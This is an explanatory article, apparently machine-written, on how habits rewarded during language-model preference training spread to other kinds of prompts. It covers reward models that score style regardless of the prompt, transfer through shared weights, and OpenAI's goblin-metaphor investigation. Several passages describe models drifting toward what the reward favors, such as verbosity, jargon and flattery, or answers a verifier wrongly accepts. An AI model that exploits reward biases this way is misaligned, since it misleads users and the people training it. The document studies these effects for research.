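# How behaviors rewarded on one kind of task spread to others in preference training

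## How preference training works and how a behavior can spread

In preference training, developers train a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. It affects the length and format of the model's answers, how sure the model sounds and when it refuses. Developers train on many kinds of prompt at once, often with one scoring model for most of them. A habit rewarded on one kind of prompt can later appear on another kind where nobody wanted it, and researchers disagree about why.

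In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei describe a small experiment in which they trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, on only 3,000 creative-writing prompts. They rewarded writing that a judge model preferred to a reference answer. The model's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 16.95% to 43.35%. They also tested the model on summarizing 831 documents. Before training, 61 of its summaries contained something the document did not support, which is an error in a summary even though invented detail is welcome in a story. After training, 202 did. The summaries also kept getting longer as training went on, although the training never rewarded summaries of any length.

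On another factual task, answering questions from supplied documents, the share of answers with unsupported content instead fell slightly, from 3.29% to 2.66%. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used a model they had trained themselves to judge whether answers contained unsupported content. When they checked this model against human labels on summaries, it caught about 61% of the faulty ones. Under those conditions, a difference of 16 answers in 2,556 could easily be noise, though a tripling is less likely to be.

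### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the better one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used such judgments to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers and the team trained the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already combined a reward model with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

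InstructGPT used one shared reward model for prompts of every kind, but some kinds were much more common than others. Open-ended generation, which includes stories, made up 45.6% of the reward model's data, while open questions made up 12.4%, summarization 4.2%, and questions about a supplied text 2.6%.

A pair can teach a model only about the ways its two answers differ, so if both are equally formal, the label carries no information about formality. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express, and they examined seven widely used datasets for both. On LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 points at equal length, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. What people preferred also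 depended on who was asked and about what. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators of two other datasets disliked them. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may contain contradictory signals.

To turn choices into scores, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden reward r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

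P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one point gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making the labels they collected as probable as possible under this formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, because only differences within a prompt count. The labels compare answers to the same prompt, so they never compare a story with a factual answer to a different prompt.

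The language model in training, called the policy and written π, then has to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

over prompts x and the answers y that it produces. The policy π_ref is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. This problem has an exact solution:

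π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The ideal policy gives each answer a probability equal to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one.

The smaller β is, the more a small difference in reward can move the model away from its starting behavior. Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to give a plain answer as a detailed one, and the detailed one scores one point higher. After training with β = 1, the plain answer is still about 1.5 times as likely as the detailed one. With β = 0.25, the detailed answer is nearly fourteen times as likely as the plain one. Developers often want a weak penalty. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that lowering β generally improved two seven-billion-parameter models on a chat benchmark, up to a point, and some researchers drop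 the penalty altogether.

The formula for π* treats each prompt separately. The probability of an elaborate answer to a factual question depends on the starting model, β, and the rewards for answers to that question, not on the rewards for stories. If training reached π* exactly, a habit could spread from stories to factual questions only if the reward also favored it on factual questions. Actual training adjusts a single set of weights, shared across all prompts, in small steps and may not reach π*.

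Instead of coming from human judgments, the reward can come from checking the answer, for example against a known solution or by running a program's tests. This is called a verifiable reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used both kinds. Their verifier for mathematics gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, while their reward model scored the whole response without access to a reference answer. A terse solution and a florid one with the same correct result earn the same reward from such a verifier but may earn quite different scores from a reward model. The verifier works only where a correct answer exists to check against.

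Three training methods recur in this literature:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the policy, makes those that beat a learned estimate of the expected reward more likely, and limits how far one update can move the policy.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that learned estimate with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves.

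DPO needs preference data, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, while PPO and GRPO can work with any reward, including a verifiable one.

### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a chatbot's factual answers become more elaborate after training that rewarded elaborate stories. At least four different things could have happened, and a user could not tell which from reading the answers.

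The simplest explanation is that the reward favored elaboration on factual prompts too. Factual questions were in the training mix, the shared reward model scored elaborate answers to them higher, and the policy shifted toward those answers, as the formula for π* predicts. Annotators may have preferred elaborate answers to factual questions, or the reward model may have learned the preference from stories and applied it to every prompt. In both cases, the policy learned to elaborate on factual questions from rewards on factual questions.

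Policy transfer, by contrast, needs no reward on factual prompts. The same weights produce the answers to every prompt, so an update made after a story also alters answers to factual questions. Tomihari (2026) derives the size of this effect in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. To a close approximation, the change on one prompt is a sum over the training answers. Each answer raises the probability of its own words by an amount scaled by its reward and by how similarly the network processes the answer's prompt and the affected one. Part of that similarity comes from the network's internal features, which are alike even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another (1 would mean identical directions). Tomihari shows that when features are this closely aligned, the feature part of a rewarded update gives its largest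 boost to the word the model had just sampled, whatever the context. The model then grows more confident in general. The rest of the similarity is more selective, so one would look there for the spread of a particular habit to particular prompts.

DPO has the same property. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how an update on a single preference pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred answer but barely changed the probability of unrelated answers. In training on a whole dataset, updates from one pair also affected related answers in other pairs, which the paper calls "semantic spillover effects".

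The clearest demonstration that sharing weights matters comes from a toy experiment. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer, which would make no difference to a model that learned each problem separately. Before training, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share was 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer differed from problem to problem and 16% when it was the same for all of them, though runs in the latter condition varied a great deal. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network.

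They also found that when the verifier rejected a wrong answer on one problem, that answer became less likely on the other problems. The experiment used a network with 101,706 parameters and two-digit answers, so it cannot establish that styles behave the same way. If they do, factual prompts in the training mix could limit a habit learned on stories, provided that the reward on those prompts disfavors the habit.

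A behavior can also spread through reused training data. Developers often reuse answers that a model produced during training, either as examples for the next model to imitate or as candidates in new preference pairs. A habit that reward made common in one setting then enters a later training set with nothing to mark where it came from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes part of its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to this loop. This kind of spread happens between rounds of training, and filtering the reused data should stop it.

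Finally, what looks like spread may be damage from the training. After its preference training, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, the model it started from, on several public tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of ability an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing in further training on ordinary text. A model that has become worse at reading a source will also put unsupported claims into its summaries, and a count of those claims would look the same if the model had instead picked up a habit of embellishing from storytelling tasks.

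Some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of what the training is meant to teach. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three language models by imitation on datasets designed to teach no particular trait, but the models' traits still shifted. In Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model, the shift was about half as large as the typical side effect of teaching a specific trait. Averaged over many runs that each taught a specific trait, the side effects also moved this model back toward its state before chat training. Almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of the effects of earlier training.

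The storytelling model's training contained no summaries, so reward on summaries cannot explain the change, and there was only one round of training, so reused outputs cannot either. That leaves policy transfer and damage. The growing length of the summaries suggests transfer, as does the model's score on difficult general prompts, which hardly moved, from 11.16% to 11.45%, when broad damage should have lowered it. The reverse experiment is harder to interpret. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only faithfulness, on summaries and questions, the creative-writing score fell from 16.95% to 9.74%, but the general score also fell by half. Caution may have spread to stories, or the model may just have become worse.

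### A test that would separate them

What the storytelling experiment lacks is a control. A clean test would start from identical copies of one model and train them on the same story prompts for the same number of updates. For one copy the reward rises with detail. For the control copy it does not depend on detail. Neither copy sees a factual prompt during training, and no outputs go back into later training data. A further copy trains on stories and factual prompts together under a shared reward, to show what the reward adds. The researchers then measure all copies on new stories and on factual questions, and they record the amount of detail separately from the number of errors. The causes predict different results on the factual questions:

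| If the cause is | Detail rewarded, stories only | Control, stories only | Factual prompts added under a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on factual prompts | No added detail | No added detail | More detail |
| Policy transfer | More detail | No added detail | More detail, unless the reward on factual prompts opposes it |
| Reused outputs | No added detail until a later model trains on the outputs | No added detail | No added detail until a later model trains on the outputs |
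| Damage from training as such | More errors | About as many errors | More errors, unless the factual prompts repair the loss |

Several existing experiments contain pieces of this design. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained a model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had more bold section headings than the other. One control reversed the pairs, and another used answers with equal numbers of headings. Neither control produced the gain seen with the original pairs, so the gain came from the preference rather than from mere exposure to such answers. Yin and colleagues trained on the same 5,000 mathematics problems, in the same order, once with a verifier and once with a reward model. Separately, they changed the prompts while keeping the reward the same. Together, these comparisons can show whether a difference comes from the prompts or from the reward.

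The control is harder to build than it sounds, because two copies that write their own answers soon start writing different ones. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, paired copies of a small model so that both received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. Across the eight pairs, the copies whose answers mattered gave the rewarded response in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while the other copies gave it in 634, so the two groups had practiced different answers. Schulz's second experiment fixed all the answers in advance. Both copies trained on identical text with the same number of rewards, and differed only in whether the rewards followed a particular answer. Schulz was studying how fast models learn a later task, not how behaviors spread, but the same design would work for studying spread. It is less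 realistic, since in ordinary reinforcement learning a model learns from answers it has just produced.

Even a matched control doesn't rule out the possibility that errors come from general damage during training. Rewarding detail may move a model further from its starting point than rewarding something arbitrary does, and a model that has moved further may have lost more of its earlier abilities. Comparing copies at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help, as would examining the errors. Invented details in a summary suggest a habit carried over from storytelling, while a misread date suggests damage.

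A test of whether a behavior has spread has to count the behavior itself. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained models on preferences from an engineering forum and tested them on cooking questions. The models often answered with the rigor of an engineer, and judges with no sense of what suits a cooking question rated those answers as helpful, so helpfulness scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

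Researchers hold four views of how behaviors spread, which lead to different expectations about such a test. The first is that the reward model gives higher scores to the same style on every prompt, and this shared reward explains most of what users notice. The second emphasizes policy transfer, in which the model applies a rewarded habit to prompts where that habit was never rewarded. The third is broader and holds that training shapes a general character, so habits that seem separate change together because they reflect one trait. The fourth is that skills such as reasoning spread widely, while style stays close to the kind of prompt on which it was rewarded.

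## The view that the reward model pays for the same style on every prompt

On the first view, behaviors hardly spread from one kind of task to another. One reward model scored answers to every kind of prompt and added points for the same surface features, such as length, headings or a confident tone, so the policy learned the same style separately on each kind of prompt.

This explanation is simple because it assumes nothing about how the policy's weights connect one prompt with another. It does require a reward model that favors certain features whatever the prompt, and there is good evidence that reward models largely do this. But the reward model is to blame for the result only if annotators wanted a different style on factual prompts, which is less clear.

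### How a reward model comes to ignore the prompt

A reward model scores the prompt and answer together, so it could apply one standard to stories and another to facts, but its training does not force it to. The Bradley-Terry loss falls whenever the gap in reward between the winning and losing answers widens, and most preference datasets contain a given pair of answers only once, under a single prompt. A model can therefore widen the gaps by learning what winning answers tend to look like, without using the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether this happens in QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. When they took answer pairs from two of the model's training datasets and replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same data, the reward gaps stayed centered on their original values.

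Mao and colleagues then split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

The prompt-free reward, r_free, depends on the answer alone. The prompt-related reward is the rest. Since only differences in reward affect preferences, the method works with the gap between two answers, A and B. The prompt-free gap d is the preference the reward model would have between A and B if it did not know the prompt. It is the number that solves

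average of σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − d ) = 1/2

over the prompts x that could have led to these two answers, with likelier prompts counting for more. After subtracting d, the reward favors neither answer on average, so any preference that remains must come from the prompt. The left side falls steadily as d grows, and a simple search finds the solution without a second model.

Suppose a detailed answer scores 2 points above a plain one when the prompt asks for a story and 1 point below it when the prompt asks for a fact, and both prompts are equally likely. Then d is 0.5, and the prompt-related gap is +1.5 for the story prompt and −1.5 for the factual one. If the detailed answer scored 2 points higher under both prompts, d would be 2 and the prompt-related gap would be zero.

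Mao and colleagues tested how ordinary training behaves when a shortcut is available. They built two datasets from preferences between Reddit comments, and in one of them the longer answer won 80% of the time. A small reward model trained on that dataset quickly learned to favor longer answers. The prompt-free gap grew in pairs where the longer answer had won and shrank in pairs where the shorter one had.

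In the other dataset, the correct label depended on the prompt. For half of the original pairs, the team added a copy with the label reversed and an extra line in the prompt asking for an answer as long or as short as possible, whichever made the reversed label correct. A reward model that used the prompt could have learned both versions. Ordinary training instead produced one whose scores depended mostly on the answer alone and strongly favored the answers that had originally lost. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs. Explicit length instructions, repeated across thousands of prompts, therefore did not make the reward model judge length by the prompt.

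The random swap on QRM-Llama3-8B is weaker evidence than it looks because most random prompts fit neither answer. If both answers explain a tax rule and the new prompt asks for a poem, the reward model can't be wrong to prefer either one.

A fairer test keeps the answers fixed and changes the prompt so that each answer is best in turn. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 such sets, each with four answers that differ in qualities such as formality and conciseness, and prompts that each suit one of them. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would be right in half of the paired comparisons and pick the best answer one time in four. Among 24 reward models, the best results were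 70% on the paired comparisons and 49% on picking the best answer. A scorer that judged correctly by the prompt in two out of five comparisons and ignored it in the rest would also reach 70%.

Current reward models therefore take the prompt into account, but far too little. They may do so even less on everyday questions, because the prompts in this benchmark indicate what kind of answer the user wants, whereas someone asking for the boiling point of ethanol rarely adds that a short answer will do.

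*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports how Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, *RMGAP*'s top scorer on paired comparisons, scored identical answers under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. Answers written for the white version of a prompt scored 0.331 points higher with that version than with the black version. Answers written for the black version also scored higher with the white version, but by only 0.153 points. A shift that applies to every answer cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt, but the difference between these two figures does not. That difference means the model gave extra reward to answers tailored to the prompt, which a completely prompt-blind reward model could not do.

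The shift that cancels out in training can still matter when developers filter a large pool of answers by raw score. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, this compares answers across prompts. They kept the top 30% of answers to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting an average score for each prompt. That left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the kept answers, depending on the reward model. If a reward model gives stories higher scores than factual answers, the filtered data will contain more stories and more of their style. This last step is an inference, because *Poolwise* measures the quality of the selected answers and not their style.

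### A worked example

The effect of ignoring the prompt is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose creative prompts supply 70% of the preference pairs, and the elaborate answer wins 80% of them. Factual prompts supply the other 30%, and there the elaborate answer wins only 40%. The reward model cannot tell the two kinds apart and knows only whether an answer is elaborate or plain. Across all the pairs, the elaborate answer wins

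0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%

of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate p corresponds to a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives +0.75 here. The factual pairs alone would have given −0.41.

According to the formula for π*, training multiplies the odds of an elaborate answer by exp(gap/β). If a policy starts out giving elaborate answers 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the pooled gap multiplies the odds by about 4.5, from 1:4 to 4.5:4, which raises the rate of elaborate answers to 53%. The correct gap for factual prompts would have multiplied the odds by 0.44 and lowered the rate to about 10%.

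| Pairs used to fit the reward | Elaborate answer wins | Reward gap | Elaborate answers after training, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative only | 80% | +1.39 | 80% |
| Factual only | 40% | −0.41 | 10% |
| Both, ignoring the prompt | 68% | +0.75 | 53% |

Most annotators of factual pairs preferred the plain answer, yet the policy became more than twice as likely to elaborate on factual questions. The mixing happened in the reward model, which averaged the labels for stories and facts, and not inside the policy. The pooled reward also produces elaborate answers to only 53% of creative prompts, below the 80% implied by the creative pairs.

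Elaboration can be rewarded on factual prompts even with a less lopsided mixture. With these win rates, the pooled reward favors it there when creative prompts supply more than a quarter of the pairs. In InstructGPT's reward data, open-ended generation outnumbered open questions by almost four to one. The same can happen if the reward model partly accounts for the prompt. If its reward for elaboration on factual prompts were a weighted average of the pooled gap and the correct gap, elaboration would rise once the pooled gap had more than 35% of the weight.

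The averaging in the example works only if the reward model fails to account for the context even where the answer reveals it. This is a strong assumption, because a reward model that never saw the prompt could still distinguish a story about a dragon from an explanation of photosynthesis, and learn that detail helps the story and hurts the explanation. Length and formatting are good candidates for this kind of error because a reward model can recognize them without understanding the text.

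### What reward models favor on ordinary questions

Length was an early worry. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference labels correlated with the length of answers. This correlation is hard to avoid because, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes, people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words. A reward model trained on these labels may end up rewarding length instead of detail.

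Because length and detail go together in natural answers, correlations cannot show which of them a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. It then rewrote each exaggerated version back into an ordinary answer. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of one rewrite and the original, reduces the influence of side effects of rewriting. The team gave the pairs to four open reward models and to three commercial chat models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

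The models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. The models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

The 89.5% figure is the most striking but the weakest evidence of a mistake, because people favored structured answers about as much as the reward models did. The two disagreed in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs, and the reward models favored traits that people did not want when they compared answers directly.

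The reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when the other was unstructured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn such small imbalances into much stronger preferences. That fits the data, but the answers differed in many ways, so annotators who picked the one with jargon may have done so for another reason. The team also found that further training on pairs that penalized a feature could weaken a reward model's preference for it.

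The pairs on length, structure and jargon used single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, the site now called LMArena, and none of the five sets came from creative writing. The experiment therefore directly supports one half of the shared-reward view. On ordinary questions, reward models give higher scores to longer answers and to jargon, so a policy trained on such questions would move toward both even without training on stories. The experiment cannot show that the preference came from stories, or that the same reward models favor these features equally on creative prompts.

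Some evidence suggests that policies follow the prompt-free part of a reward. Mao and colleagues used reward models to pick the best and worst of several answers from an eight-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that reports win rates with and without a correction for length. With an ordinary reward model, the policy won 38.8% of comparisons before the correction and 30.5% after it. With a reward model trained mainly on pairs with small prompt-free gaps, it won 42.3% before and 40.6% after. Length therefore seems to account for about eight points of the first policy's win rate and less than two of the second's. The ordinary reward model had learned from Reddit comments, while the policy was answering general instructions, so the preference for length carried over from one kind of text to another.

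### Whether people want the same style everywhere

If annotators want headings on every kind of prompt, a reward model that rewards headings everywhere is working as intended. The reward model in the pooled example goes wrong only because annotators' preferences differ between creative and factual prompts. Movva and colleagues provide the most detailed measurement of this difference, and they didn't decide in advance which features to look for.

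Their method, published in October 2025, converts both answers in a pair into text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data by a few active features at a time, then summarizes each difference using an average of four of its 32 features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, for example "uses emojis". The team kept a description only if it also matched the feature in held-out pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning at equal length. The features captured 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

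Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF (conversations collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant), PRISM (conversations about contested values), Community Alignment, a set of Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. Across several datasets, people preferred direct, on-topic answers, and they preferred structured formatting to paragraphs. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs.

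Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes, but jokes hurt an answer in HH-RLHF. The largest effect on LMArena was the 31-point penalty for refusals, while HH-RLHF had a 14-point penalty for going along with violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets has to infer from context which preferences apply. If it cannot, it will average them, as in the worked example.

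Sensible judgments about particular answers could teach a reward model a bad general rule. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the drop. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. They warn that a reward model could learn to penalize the subject itself, even when users ask about it.

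They also tested how much the prompt helps in predicting which answer people choose, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the answers alone had an average AUC of 0.717. Adding the prompt raised this to 0.722, and allowing the effect of an answer to depend on the prompt raised it to 0.726. A supporter of the shared-reward view can argue that reward models neglect the prompt because, on these data, doing so barely worsens their predictions.

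Movva and colleagues favor another possible explanation for the result, which is that answers often reveal the prompt. One that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" already contains what the user asked for, so a predictor that looks only at the answer still has much of the context. The gain on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674, was also larger than the average. The team had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might determine most of the labels there and embeddings probably don't capture it. The finding therefore applies more to advice and opinion than to the factual prompts on which users complain about elaboration.

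In a further experiment, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a reward model on the edited data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. This is the 37% safety gain reported in the paper's summary. It refers to percentage points of reward model accuracy, not to how often a chatbot behaves safely. Accuracy in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

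The original score of 8.9%, far below guessing, shows that a reward model can thoroughly absorb what one group of users likes and apply it to a test with different standards. But the correction did not disturb scores elsewhere, so at least this preference was fairly self-contained. Refusals may be a special case, since they are easy to recognize and occur mostly on one kind of prompt, while length and formatting matter on every kind.

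Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found a similar pattern by another method. They had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of each trait on a list of known traits, then compared those marks with the human votes. Their measure runs from −1 to 1 and combines how far the marks and votes agree beyond chance with how often the two answers differ in the trait.

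On Chatbot Arena, people most favored structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), with confidence at 0.10. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged every pair, verbosity scored between 0.30 and 0.37 for people and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Experts favored it less than other annotators did. People in PRISM also favored verbosity and confidence, but they preferred politer and less casual language than people on Chatbot Arena did. Movva and colleagues likewise found that an informal tone did well on LMArena and badly in PRISM.

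Datasets differ in both their annotators and their prompts, so a difference in preferences between them could come from either. PRISM's annotators might like formality on every topic, or anyone might want it in a conversation about abortion. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, compared topics within Chatbot Arena alone. They had GPT-4o infer why the user preferred one answer in each of 18,319 conversations and grouped the reasons into 21 categories. Humor and engagement were rarely reasons in computer science but mattered in the arts and humanities, where clarity, accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness mattered less than average.

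GPT-4o inferred thoroughness as a reason in 39% of all conversations and conciseness in 15%. Conciseness came up most in general knowledge and sports, and thoroughness in politics and in agriculture and food. This gives limited support to the worked example's assumption that people want plainer answers to simple factual questions. GPT-4o had the topic in its input, so it may have supplied the reasons that usually go with that topic. Vodrahalli and colleagues also gave 50 people a list of possible reasons and let them select several. Their selections included GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time, but they could see the topic too.

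These datasets favor a narrower version of the shared-reward view. Annotators' preferences about humor, formality and refusal depend heavily on context, so a reward model that missed the context would get them wrong. But the preference for length and formatting recurs almost everywhere. The reward model may favor those two features without confusing stories with factual questions, since many annotators also chose the longer, more heavily formatted answers to questions.

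### What a shared reward cannot explain

Rewards on factual prompts can change factual answers only if training includes factual prompts. Yu and colleagues trained their storytelling model without factual prompts, so this view cannot explain why its summaries grew longer and less faithful.

This view also cannot explain Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. The verifier accepted the same answers throughout, so if only the reward mattered, there would be no difference between a shared network and separate copies.

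A supporter can reply that companies train chatbots on factual prompts as well as stories. The reward on those factual prompts may explain most of what users notice in a deployed model, even if transfer through the weights also occurs. That is plausible, and none of the reward model studies described here rules it out. They measure what reward models and annotators prefer. Those that also train a policy, such as the study by Mao and colleagues, test its overall quality but do not compare its style on creative and factual prompts.

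Measuring how much of the spread is due to the reward would require training two policies on the same mixture of prompts, one with the full reward and one with the reward's prompt-free part removed on factual prompts. Any elaboration on factual prompts that disappeared in the second policy would be due to the shared reward, and any that remained would have another cause. The method of Mao and colleagues cannot yet supply the second reward. They caution that real rewards may not divide neatly into a sum of two parts, so they use the split to choose training pairs rather than to score answers.

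## The view that the model carries a rewarded habit to prompts where it was never rewarded

On the second view, a habit spreads through the policy's shared weights and appears on prompts where no reward favored it. The best-known example in deployed models is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI published a description of the reward it blames for this habit and a measurement of what happened where that reward did not apply.

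### OpenAI's goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

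The increase in goblin mentions did not alarm anyone until a larger one came with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that the mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. When a user chooses a personality, ChatGPT adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt asked for enthusiasm about science and "playful use of language".

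OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without either word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the words were unrelated to the score, one would expect about half. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the bonus was. The reward may also have favored playful answers in general, some of which happened to mention goblins. This makes little difference to training, since the reward applies to the whole answer and so credits every word in it.

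OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins in other conversations. To find out why, the team tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

Equal relative growth in Nerdy and other responses is compatible with goblins being concentrated in the Nerdy ones. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). Suppose the word appears once in 10,000 ordinary answers and 78 times in 10,000 Nerdy ones. If training triples both rates, they become 3 and 234, and the ratio is still 78. Since ordinary answers are 39 times as numerous, they also still contain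 a third of all the goblins.

### How an update on one prompt changes another

Suppose the model has given answer y to prompt x, and the answer scored better than expected. Training moves the weights in the direction that makes y more likely, which is the gradient of log π(y | x). The size of the move is the learning rate η times the advantage A, the amount by which the reward exceeded the expected reward. For a small step, the effect on an answer y′ to another prompt x′ is

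change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨ ∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(y | x) ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. It is large and positive if the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero if they depend on different weights. If it is negative, the update makes y′ less likely.

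*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) works out this kind of relation for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Tomihari does so for training with rewards. Ren and Sutherland first illustrate it with a network that reads handwritten digits. Training the network on an image of a 4 also made it more likely to read similar-looking images, including some 9s, as 4s, and barely affected how it read the rest.

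They then fine-tuned small language models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the models assigned to various answers to 500 of the questions. The correct answer to each question became more likely, and scrambled versions of it became less likely. Answers that belonged to a different question in the training set also became more likely, though more slowly than the correct answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucination, in which the model uses material from one question to answer another.

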